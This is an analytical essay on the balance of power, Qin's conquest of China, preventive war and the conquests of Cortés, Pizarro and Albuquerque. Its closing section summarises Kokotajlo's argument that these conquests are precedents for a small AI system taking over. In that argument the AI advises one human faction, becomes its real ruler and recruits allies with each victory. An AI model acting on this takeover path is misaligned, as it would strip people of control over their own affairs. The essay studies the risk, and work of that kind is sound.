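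Wilkinson concludes that no configuration is normal. A single state leads in 57 of the codings, and there are two or more great powers in another 57. Neither condition was more stable. Two or more great powers gave way to a single leader by the next coding in 13 of 57 cases, and periods with a single leader ended by the next coding in 13 of 56. Although the totals are equal, eras differed greatly. Every coding from 925 to 1250 has at least two great powers, while 21 of the 24 codings from 1275 to 1850 have only one.

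However, being the only great power is much less than dominance. Only the first two rows of the table, a fifth of the codings, describe hegemony or more, and eight of those 23 codings come from the early Zhou dynasty at the start of the list. Dominance also tended to come gradually. In 12 of the 13 cases where a system with several great powers came under a single leader, the next coding was unipolar. In the other case, East Asia went from several great powers to an empire in one step, between 725 and 750.

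These figures depend on how strictly one applies the labels. Wilkinson codes East Asia in 1700 as a universal empire under the Manchus, although Burma and Siam were still independent. Because the codings are 25 years apart, the list also undercounts short-lived dominance. Qin ruled all of China from 221 to 206 BC, between the codings for 225 and 200 BC, so the best-known unification in the record is not coded as an empire.

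Wilkinson, in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, codes the distribution of power among Egypt, Mesopotamia and their neighbours at ten-year intervals and finds mostly multipolar and unipolar periods. Assyria tried most often to take over the whole system and Egypt came closest, but neither succeeded before 700 BC. The sequence of configurations resembles what European balance-of-power theory predicts, but Wilkinson finds that the states did not behave as the theory predicts, so the balance may have had other causes.

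Scholars disagree about how much of balance-of-power theory survives. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009), in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, criticized *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), the article version of the eight-case test. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and found strong evidence against the idea that balance is the natural condition of world politics. But in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he allowed that a weak version may survive, one that keeps the pressures Waltz described but drops his prediction about where they lead. That seems the most the evidence can support. States often feel pressure to resist a potential hegemon, but whether enough of them resist in time varies a great deal.

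### How Qin conquered the Warring States

For about three centuries, ancient China behaved much as the theory predicts. Hui dates the start of the system to 656 BC, when the northern state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, a large southern state expanding towards the centre. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overextended itself, and fell to its own neighbour Yue in 473. By the fourth century BC, seven large states remained: Qin in the west, Qi in the east, Chu in the south, Yan in the north-east, and Zhao, Wei and Han between them.

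Wei was the first of the seven states to try to dominate the others. It attacked Zhao in 354 BC and Han ten years later, but Qi intervened and defeated it both times. Qi then became the leading state and tried to do the same, but five states nearly destroyed it in 284. Qin had been weaker than most of the others, and between 419 and 385 it had lost important territory to Wei.

In 356 BC, Qin began reforms modelled largely on those of its rivals, especially Wei, but more thorough. It removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. A hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages allowed the court to reach individual households. Qin gave land to all registered men, then took almost everything they produced above subsistence in tax, which by one estimate was nearly two-thirds of a household's output. It also conscripted these men, rewarding success in battle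 with land and honours and punishing desertion with torture or death.

The reforms led Qin to start wars far more often. Hui finds that in the three centuries before them, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

The other states formed only eight alliances against Qin in response to 51 wars. In *Balancing in Ancient China*, Qi Haixia lists these alliances alongside the coalitions against the states of Wei and Qi and judges whether each succeeded.

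| Date (BC) | Target | Members | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Wei | Qi, Chu, Qin, Zhao | yes |
| 342 | Wei | Qi, Han, Zhao, Qin | yes |
| 318 | Qin | Wei, Han, Zhao; Yan and Chu sent no troops | no |
| 298–296 | Qin | Qi, Han, Wei | yes |
| 294–286 | Qin | Han, Wei | no |
| 287 | Qin | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | yes |
| 284 | Qi | Qin, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | yes |
| 274 | Qin | Qi, Wei | no |
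| 259–257 | Qin | Chu, Wei, Zhao | yes |
| 247 | Qin | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | yes |
| 241 | Qin | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | no |

Hui counts only three successful coalitions against Qin, while Qi Haixia counts four. On either count, no coalition against Qin included all six other states or did it lasting damage. The coalition of 284 BCE against the state of Qi, however, permanently removed it as a serious contender. Qin belonged to that coalition, so the other states' most effective act of balancing helped the eventual winner.

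Qin was also unusually good at preventing or breaking up alliances. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Chu and Qi, each stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu agreed but received only 6. Its king was furious and attacked Qin twice. Qi did not help him, and he lost badly, giving up 600 *li* of Chu's territory. In 247 BC a Wei general led five states to victory over Qin. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

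The six states also gave Qin many of its opportunities by fighting one another. Hui counts 27 wars among them after 356, more than a quarter of all the wars involving great powers. Zhao built a new cavalry force in 307, but used it to conquer a smaller neighbour. In 279, Zhao agreed to a peace with Qin, which wanted its rear secure before it invaded Chu. Qin took the western half of Chu's territory that year and attacked Zhao in 262.

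All three coalitions against Wei and Qi succeeded, while coalitions against Qin did poorly. Qi Haixia argues that Wei and Qi provoked a fierce response by violating a norm against annexing a major state outright, while Qin at first took only pieces of territory. The table gives this explanation limited support. By Qi Haixia's coding, the target had violently annexed a large state in five of the eleven cases. Four of those five coalitions succeeded, compared with three of the other six. But the coalition of 274, formed after Qin had broken the norm, had only two members. The coalitions against Qin in 287 and 247 were larger, although by the same coding Qin had not broken the norm in those two cases.

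Hui puts more weight on timing. Wei and then Qi looked like the greater danger for most of the fourth century, and Qin became the unmistakable threat only after Qi's defeat in 284. By 257 Qin held about half of the system's territory. A coalition of all the other states can in principle outweigh any state with less than half of the total resources, but beyond that point even a perfect coalition may be too weak. The six states therefore had about 27 years in which the threat was obvious and they were still clearly stronger together. They had already lost much of their strength by then, and Qin killed captured soldiers in large numbers to keep the six states from recovering. These losses also explain why they did not catch up by copying Qin. All of them had tried some of the same reforms earlier, but they kept losing the land and men they needed to carry out more.

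Qin conquered its six rivals within ten years, but the advantage that made this possible had taken 120 years to build. When Qin launched its final wars in 236 BC, Han and Wei were no larger than a single Qin prefecture, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half of their land. Qin conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

### Why the bids for hegemony failed in Europe

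The German historian Ludwig Dehio counted six failed bids for hegemony in modern Europe, by Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. These failures are the main evidence for balance-of-power theory, but six cases are not many. Even if each bid had a one-in-four chance of success, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of all six failing (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18).

It is also unclear how far balancing explains the defeats of Hitler and Napoleon. Some of Hitler's most important enemies fought him only after he forced them to. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and joined the war when Germany invaded it in 1941. The United States did much to arm Britain but entered the European war only after Germany declared war on it. The political scientist John Vasquez argues that Napoleon, too, lost because he overextended himself. Hui replies that anyone who wants to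 rule a whole system of states must eventually attack neutral states and allies. She thinks the outcome depends on whether the conqueror can choose the order of those attacks, as Qin did.

Dehio argued that outside powers preserved the balance in Europe. Whenever one state came close to dominating the centre of the continent, new powers from the edge of the system, most notably Russia and the United States, entered the contest with resources that the would-be hegemon had not been able to seize. The Chinese states had no such outside power to check Qin. The Xiongnu of the Mongolian steppe might have become one, but they united only around 209 BC, after Qin had won. Powers on the edge do not always preserve the balance, though. Qin was itself on the western edge of its system, and Rome entered the Greek world from outside and took it over.

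Britain was partly inside the system and partly outside it. Qi Haixia argues that Britain was decisive against Napoleon because it kept fighting and paid other states to join. In terms of the earlier example, Britain was the member for whom resisting was worthwhile whatever the others did. In China, the state of Qi was in a similar position, because it was very strong and far from Qin. But after Qi was nearly destroyed in 284 BC, it mostly stayed neutral, and it did not join the last three coalitions.

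Geography may explain some of the difference. Europe's mountain ranges and the English Channel make conquest harder. Hui objects that China also had mountains and great rivers, which had helped separate states to form there. This is a good objection about mountains, but it is weaker about the Channel, because Qin could march to every one of its rivals, while Napoleon could reach Moscow by land but never reached London.

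Hui's own explanation is the cost of raising armies and governing conquered land. The first European states to seek domination, France and the Habsburg monarchy, hired mercenaries, borrowed at very high interest rates and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but left the states poorer and weaker, so victories seldom led to lasting gains. France abandoned many of these methods only after the Revolution, when it introduced conscription and direct rule. Under Napoleon, it came close to dominating the continent.

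Even then, France relied on its allies for half of the roughly 600,000 men with whom Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812. According to the Chinese histories, Qin sent 600,000 of its own subjects against Chu. All the Warring States together had perhaps 20 million people, so Qin would have put more than 3 per cent of its population into that one campaign, though ancient army sizes are often exaggerated. France had about 25 million people and sent little more than 1 per cent of them to Russia. Napoleon's allies could also desert him, and Prussia and Austria both changed sides in 1813.

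Other scholars have doubts about this account. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, cited by Qi Haixia, points out that early Chinese states also used self-defeating methods, and questions whether those methods really reduced anyone's power in Europe. The political scientist Jørgen Møller traces the difference to privileged groups in Europe that could restrain their rulers, which the Chinese states lacked. His explanation is compatible with Hui's, since a king who could not tax his nobles had good reason to borrow and sell offices.

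Of these explanations, outside powers matter most for whether one actor could dominate the whole world. Europe's balance of power survived two world wars with the help of states whose strength lay largely outside Europe, but a global system has no outside powers to bring in.

### Whether states now balance against the United States or China

The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States as the only superpower. Many realists, who think states compete for power and security, expected other states to balance against it. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that all French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power. But France did not arm or form an alliance against the United States, and no group of major powers did either.

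Some scholars responded by widening the definition of balancing to include "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy to restrain a stronger state. They applied the term to French and German opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics answered that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate* (2009), another post on Duck of Minerva, mocks the effort to rescue the theory, since neither country was preparing for a possible war with the United States. The critics have the better case, because the theory can hardly be wrong if any disagreement with the strongest state counts as balancing.

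Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth offered a different explanation in their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*, arguing that the American lead was so large that balancing against it would remain prohibitively expensive for the other major powers. This reverses the usual logic, because it implies that a state is more likely to provoke a coalition while it is rising than once it is far ahead. A 2011 journal issue on the book, also titled *World Out of Balance*, notes, however, that the European Union, China and others together had enough economic power to balance the United States easily. Balancing was therefore prohibitively expensive only if they could not combine, which is the collective action problem again. Nuclear weapons may also have made an alliance less urgent, because a state that can deter an invasion by itself has less need for partners.

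Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the world is still neither bipolar nor multipolar, and that the United States is safely ahead of China and very far ahead of everyone else. Shifrinson agrees in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that the United States is the most powerful state but disputes that its primacy is secure. Toft sees a shift to two great powers in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, and Motin counts three, including Russia. They disagree partly because they measure power differently. China ranks much higher on GDP than on Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita.

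Motin points out that the modern era has had no system with three great powers. Wilkinson's East Asian list has six such periods. By the next coding, 25 years later, four had given way to a single leading state and two to a larger number of great powers. None had become bipolar, although the American political scientist William Fox suggested in 1944 that three-power systems tend to end that way. Six cases are too few to settle whether he was right, and a short bipolar phase could easily have come and gone between codings.

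China's military build-up since the 1990s is the clearest candidate for balancing against the United States, because it has concentrated on weapons that would keep American ships and aircraft away from China's coast. China also cooperates closely with Russia, but the two countries had no mutual defence treaty when Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2023. Among American allies, Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending sharply, and Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help.

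Whether Japan and Australia are balancing depends on whether one looks at East Asia or the whole world. In East Asia, China is the potential hegemon, and the two countries are arming and working with a distant power, the United States, to check it, much as the theory predicts. Globally, the United States is still the strongest state. By the strict definition in *The Balance of Power in World History*, a country that joins the strongest state against a regional rival is bandwagoning.

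## Whether fast shifts in power provoke war

A state that sees a rival overtaking it can look for allies or attack while it is still stronger. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war. Levy distinguishes it from pre-emptive war, in which a state does not want to fight but believes it has no choice. A preventive attacker wants a war now because it expects a worse one later. If states usually respond to a fast rise by attacking, an actor on its way to dominance would have to win a war before its advantage was complete.

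### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally some peaceful division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked in 1995 why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and gain by exaggerating both, so rivals cannot simply take their word.

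Another reason, the commitment problem, applies even if neither side has secrets. A rising state would like to avoid war until it is stronger, so it has good reason to promise not to exploit its future strength. The declining state would like to accept, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, and the rising state will demand more once it is strong enough. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

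### When the declining state attacks

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to provoke war. Suppose two states are dividing a prize, such as a disputed province, that yields one unit of benefit every year. If they fight this year, the rising state wins with probability p. If they fight in any later year, it wins with probability q. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, but the war destroys a share d of its value. A benefit that comes a year later is worth r times as much, so the undamaged prize is worth 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r).

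If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − r).

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the entire benefit. From next year, the rising state will accept nothing less than it could win by fighting, which leaves the declining state with at most 1 − q(1 − d) a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + r[1 − q(1 − d)] / (1 − r).

Attacking is better if the first expression is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − r) and rearranging gives

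rq − p > d / (1 − d).

Powell states the result for very patient states, for which r is close to 1 and the left side is the shift in power, q − p.

With p = 0.3, q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the left side is 0.42, so the declining state attacks unless war would destroy about 30 per cent of the prize or more. If the prize is worth 10 and war would destroy 20 per cent of it, the declining state can expect 5.6 from attacking and the rising state 2.4. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gave the declining state 6 and the rising state 4. But the rising state cannot be held to that split next year, and without it the declining state can count on no more than 4.24 if it doesn't attack.

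A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising state can let its rival keep most of the prize for many years before growing strong enough to take it. If the shift takes n years, the condition becomes rⁿq − p > d/(1 − d), and the declining state attacks if this holds for any part of the shift. In the table, the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 in equal yearly steps. The figures show the percentage of the prize that a war would have to destroy to deter the declining state from attacking.

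| Length of the shift | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 33 |
| 5 years | 15 | 30 |
| 10 years | 3 | 26 |
| 20 years | 0 | 19 |

Slow shifts are safe in the first column, where states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, but much less safe in the second, where the rate is only 2 per cent. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) uses a more general model and also finds that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

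Powell shows that the same logic explains some wars in which neither state is growing. If attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which is a sudden shift in power. A concession can also shift power suddenly if it includes a mountain pass or a line of fortresses, as Czechoslovakia's concession did in 1938.

### Doubts about the model

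Powell is cautious about how many wars the model explains. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that the model's condition for war seems to require a very large shift in power, and that a declining state can offset part of the shift by spending more on arms. A rising state that can borrow or obtain foreign aid can also offer its rival more now. The best statistical evidence he cites supports the model's logic but provides little evidence about war, because it comes from American state politics. Parties that expect to lose control of a state legislature are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to undo.

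The model also takes the shift as given, but governments often choose to bring it about. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from making it, and there is no war. War becomes a danger when the state can hide the investment. It may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Similar reasoning lay behind proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and it now appears in warnings about attacks on a leading AI developer.

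The declining state may also be wrong to assume that its rival will be hostile. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure of its rival's intentions and responds with limited containment. Containment leaves a hostile state less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so the rival's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In that model, even a large shift leads to preventive war only when the two states' aims are known to conflict.

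Monteiro and Debs (2018) raise a different objection in *An Economic Theory of War*. The model implies that a rising state should avoid war because it will be stronger later, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising. Germany fits the model better than this suggests. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he meant to act by then at the latest. Germany was rising, but he expected it to decline, which gave him a reason to attack that a steadily rising state lacks.

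### Power transitions and Allison's sixteen cases

In an older theory, published in 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is most secure when one satisfied state is far stronger than the rest, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with it. Balance-of-power theory predicts roughly the opposite, that equality between states helps prevent war. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler reported that the strongest states fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and then only about half the time.

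In power transition theory, the challenger starts the war because it is dissatisfied with the existing order, while in Powell's model the declining state attacks. Unlike Powell's model, power transition theory concerns industrial growth over generations, so it applies less to sudden shifts.

The best-known recent version is Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison calls the danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. He lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts twelve that ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise against Portugal, the American rise against Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s.

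Twelve out of sixteen is 75 per cent, but that figure means little without knowing how often great powers went to war when neither was overtaking the other. European great powers fought often between 1500 and 1815, so many pairs would have gone to war over such long periods anyway. The list also consists largely of famous rivalries, and rivalries often become famous because they end in war. Even if the cases were a random sample, sixteen would be too few for a precise estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 93 per cent. The cases are also not independent, since Germany is the rising power in four of them.

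Several of Allison's classifications are also doubtful. He counts the war between the United States and Japan, but in 1941 Japan's economy was only about a fifth the size of America's and not close to overtaking it. He also treats Russia as the rising power in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Doran, in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, describes Russia at that time as relatively weakened, and traces the crisis to France's attempt to take over Russia's role as a protector of Christians in the Ottoman Empire. One of the peaceful cases is Germany since the 1990s, but it has been an ally of Britain and France, under American protection, so the case is a poor test of whether rivals can avoid war.

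Allison's count may still be a fair warning that overtaking is dangerous, but it cannot show that fast overtaking is more dangerous than slow, because he does not sort the cases by speed.

### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

Germany in 1914 is the standard example of a great power that fought because it feared decline. Its economy was still growing, but Russia had more than twice as many people and had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. German war plans depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, so even a modest improvement in Russian railways could greatly reduce Germany's chances.

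Doran's theory of power cycles helps explain why a growing state might feel this way. He argues that leaders cannot predict when their state's share of total power will peak, and that the shock of discovering the peak makes them more likely to overreact.

In December 1912 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called for war "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Levy writes that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would get the blame.

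Whether this fits Powell's condition depends on how destructive German leaders expected the war to be. If a very patient government expected it to destroy 10 per cent of what was at stake, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of victory would meet the condition. If it expected 40 per cent to be destroyed, the shift would have to be 67 points, which no railway programme could plausibly have produced. The model is hard to reconcile with the views of Moltke, who pressed hardest for war but wrote in late July that it would ruin the civilisation of most of Europe for decades.

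Fearon uses the July crisis to illustrate his other explanation, misjudged resolve. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Britain did not warn Germany strongly until 29 July. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, then briefly urged Austria to hold back. This suggests he had hoped for a smaller war or a diplomatic victory, and that a clearer British warning might have mattered.

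Russia's behaviour also fits the commitment explanation poorly. If Russia was growing stronger, it should have given way over Serbia and waited until 1917. But it had backed down in a similar crisis in 1909, and its leaders believed they would lose their standing in the Balkans if they did so again. Fear of Russian growth probably explains why the German army preferred war in 1914 to war later, but it does not explain the whole crisis. Powell's model treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out the disagreement between Moltke and Bethmann.

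### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop its own decline, although it lost power much faster than Germany had feared losing ground to Russia. Its allies in Eastern Europe overthrew their communist governments in 1989, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December. Russia kept only about half of the Soviet population. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth put the American share of the major powers' military spending in 2009 at 63 per cent.

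Nuclear deterrence is an obvious reason, and Powell's condition shows how strong its effect could be. The left side, rq − p, cannot exceed 1, and the right side reaches 1 when war would destroy half the prize. Beyond that point, no shift in power, however large or fast, makes an attack worthwhile. A nuclear war between the superpowers would have destroyed much more than half the prize. Nuclear weapons also made decline less frightening. Russia in 1992 was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, but it could still destroy any country that invaded it.

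In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to use the army to keep control of Eastern Europe, partly because holding the region had become expensive and he wanted Western trade and credit for his reforms. Deterrence cannot explain his choice, because the United States had not intervened when the Soviet Union used its army this way in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The causes of the decline were also largely domestic. In the model, a declining state that wins a war escapes the consequences of its decline, but defeating the United States would not have repaired the Soviet economy or ended the independence movements in the Soviet republics. The attempt to stop the shift by force came from within the state in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to seize power the day before several republics were due to sign a treaty that would have transferred much of the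 central government's authority to them. Much like Powell's declining state, the officials faced a large and imminent loss of power, and they acted while they still controlled the army and the police. The coup failed within three days and sped up the collapse.

Surprise also mattered, because a state can attack to prevent a decline only if it sees the decline coming. Soviet leaders knew in the early 1980s that their economy was falling behind, and Gorbachev introduced his reforms in response, but almost nobody in Moscow or Washington expected the country to break up within a few years. By the time the danger was clear, the Soviet Union had already lost much of the power that a preventive war would have protected.

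One case cannot show which of these causes mattered most, and deterrence alone may have prevented a superpower war. But the collapse shows that a very fast shift can leave one state far ahead without a great-power war. It also suggests that a state may provoke less resistance when it gains its lead from a rival's collapse than when it builds up its own forces, because attacking it would do little to undo the collapse.

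The commitment problem persisted after 1991. During the talks on German reunification in 1990, Western officials gave Soviet leaders oral assurances that NATO would not move east. Whether these covered more than East Germany is disputed, but no treaty made them binding, and NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. In a study summarised by India's World, the political scientist Barry Posen argues that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to prevent a further shift in power, because Ukraine's army was growing stronger and its ties with NATO closer. His argument explains the timing of the invasion better than Russia's aims. In 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he wanted more than to stop Ukraine from becoming stronger.

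## Conquest by small forces: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Aztec and Inca rulers had much less warning of the Spaniards than Germany had of Russia's growth before 1914, and the forces that reached them looked too small to threaten an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and within two and a half years he and his local allies had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque seized some of Asia's richest ports with between one and two thousand men at a time. Some writers on AI treat these conquests as evidence that an actor can start with almost nothing and quickly dominate far larger opponents.

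### Cortés in Mexico

Three allied cities, led by Tenochtitlan, ran the Aztec Empire. They taxed several million people but mostly left them under their own rulers. Cortés landed near what is now Veracruz in April 1519. The governor of Cuba had appointed him to explore and trade, then tried to stop him from sailing, so he had no legal authority to conquer.

Cortés soon reached Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the empire for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo describes the encounter in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an Oxford University Press essay. The Tlaxcalans and their Otomi allies fought the Spaniards in early September, but the Tlaxcalans then decided to join them. During the war, Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of warriors, along with food, a refuge and knowledge of local terrain and tactics.

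In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, as the guest of the emperor, Moctezuma. He took Moctezuma captive and tried to rule through him. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with roughly twice as many men to arrest Cortés. Cortés left a garrison in the city, surprised Narváez near the coast and recruited most of the defeated men. Meanwhile the garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died during the fighting. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled, losing several hundred men and many more of their allies. Holding the emperor gave Cortés some months of influence, but not enough control to hold the city once it revolted.

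Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala and built a larger alliance. Smallpox, which had come with Narváez's expedition, reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Around the end of the year Tetzcoco, one of the three ruling cities, joined Cortés. A Spanish shipbuilder made 13 boats, which Tlaxcalan porters carried to the lake in pieces. The boats helped cut off Tenochtitlan's supplies. The siege began in May 1521 and ended on 13 August, when the last emperor surrendered.

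The historian Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), estimates that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the besiegers. Kirkus Reviews' *Matthew Restall* reports his estimate that native soldiers outnumbered Spaniards 200 to one and that the combined force was four to five times as large as the enemy's. With about 1,000 Spaniards, this implies some 200,000 attackers and 40,000 to 50,000 defenders. The allies decided for themselves when to fight. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards at the end of June and executed them on the main temple, tens of thousands of allies went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

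The fall of the city did not give Spain control of the country. Restall describes Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala as the two states then in a position to consolidate power in the region. Spanish-led armies, still mostly native, fought in and around the former empire for another 26 years. The last independent Maya kingdom, farther south, held out until 1697.

### Pizarro in Peru

The Inca Empire was larger, with perhaps 10 million people. Around 1527 its emperor died, probably in an epidemic, and two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro reached him at Cajamarca, in the northern highlands, in November 1532. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

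Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square on 16 November. Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards, hidden in the buildings around the square, attacked with cannon, cavalry and swords. They killed thousands and captured Atahualpa, apparently without losing a single Spaniard. Atahualpa's army did not attack, perhaps because doing so would have endangered him. Pizarro issued orders through Atahualpa for eight months, collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and then had him killed.

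Many of Huáscar's supporters saw the Spaniards as allies against Atahualpa's generals. So did some of the peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca. With their help Pizarro entered the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533 and installed a brother of Huáscar, Manco Inca, as a puppet emperor.

In 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cuzco with an army many times larger. His forces wiped out four relief columns in the mountains and also attacked Lima, but native allies helped the Spaniards hold both cities. The siege of Cuzco failed after about ten months, and Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a remote region where his successors ruled until 1572. The Spaniards had captured the emperor in an afternoon and taken the capital within a year, but they needed four decades to subdue the whole country.

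### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Vasco da Gama reached Calicut in India in May 1498. The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019) describes Portugal as the dominant power in the Indian Ocean by the time Albuquerque died in December 1515. Portugal planned to hold the ports that commanded the main sea routes and control the trade passing through them.

In 1507 Albuquerque forced Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, to pay tribute, but several of his captains deserted and he had to leave. In 1509 his predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, destroyed an Egyptian and Indian fleet off Diu. As governor, Albuquerque took Goa early in 1510, lost it within months, and retook it in November with about 1,500 Portuguese and the help of Timoji, a Hindu privateer. In August 1511 he captured Malacca, which commanded the strait leading to the South China Sea. He had about 1,200 men,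 some of them Indian, and Chinese merchants in the harbour lent him boats. He returned to Hormuz in 1515 and secured it.

Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016), a review of Roger Crowley's history of these campaigns, credits Albuquerque with a "throttlehold" on Asian sea trade and notes that he gained it without the help of disease. But he conquered no large state. According to Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook account, the Portuguese took their bases by force only from small and weak states. Their control of the sea was also incomplete. In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, but his scaling ladders broke and the defenders drove his men off. By mid-century merchants were again shipping large amounts of pepper through the Red Sea.

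### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses these conquests to dispute a common argument that no single AI system is likely to take over the world. On this view, an actor can take over only if it has more power than everyone else combined, so it must start out as something like a major state or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. A new AI system starts with very little, and any explosive progress in AI would probably happen in many places at once, so no single system is likely to get that far ahead. Kokotajlo attributes this view to the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, though the summary is his own.

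Kokotajlo's argument has four premises about the conquerors:

1. They had only a tiny fraction of the world's resources.
2. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not much better.
3. They knew very little about the places they invaded.
4. They fought among themselves.

They nevertheless conquered large regions within a few years. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. It might advise one group of humans in a conflict with another, then become the real ruler of the winning side. He presents the history as suggestive and does not claim it proves anything about AI.

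### Starting resources and the role of allies

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, but on Restall's figures, the army that took the city outnumbered its defenders by at least four to one. Mexico is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that a conqueror must outweigh everyone else at the start of a conquest, though the siege fits the narrower claim that the winning side must be stronger than those still resisting when the decisive battle comes.

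Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential and makes them central to his own model. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by seeming more likely than any rival to win the obedience of others, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle. Hui described something similar in ancient China, where each conquest could provide the resources for the next.

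A commenter on the talk inferred from this model that once conquerors gain more strength from each victory than they lose, the size of the final conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to recruit and conquer, and much less on the size of the original advantage. If so, it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire ten thousand times their number, because a Mexico with twice as many people would also have had twice as many potential allies.

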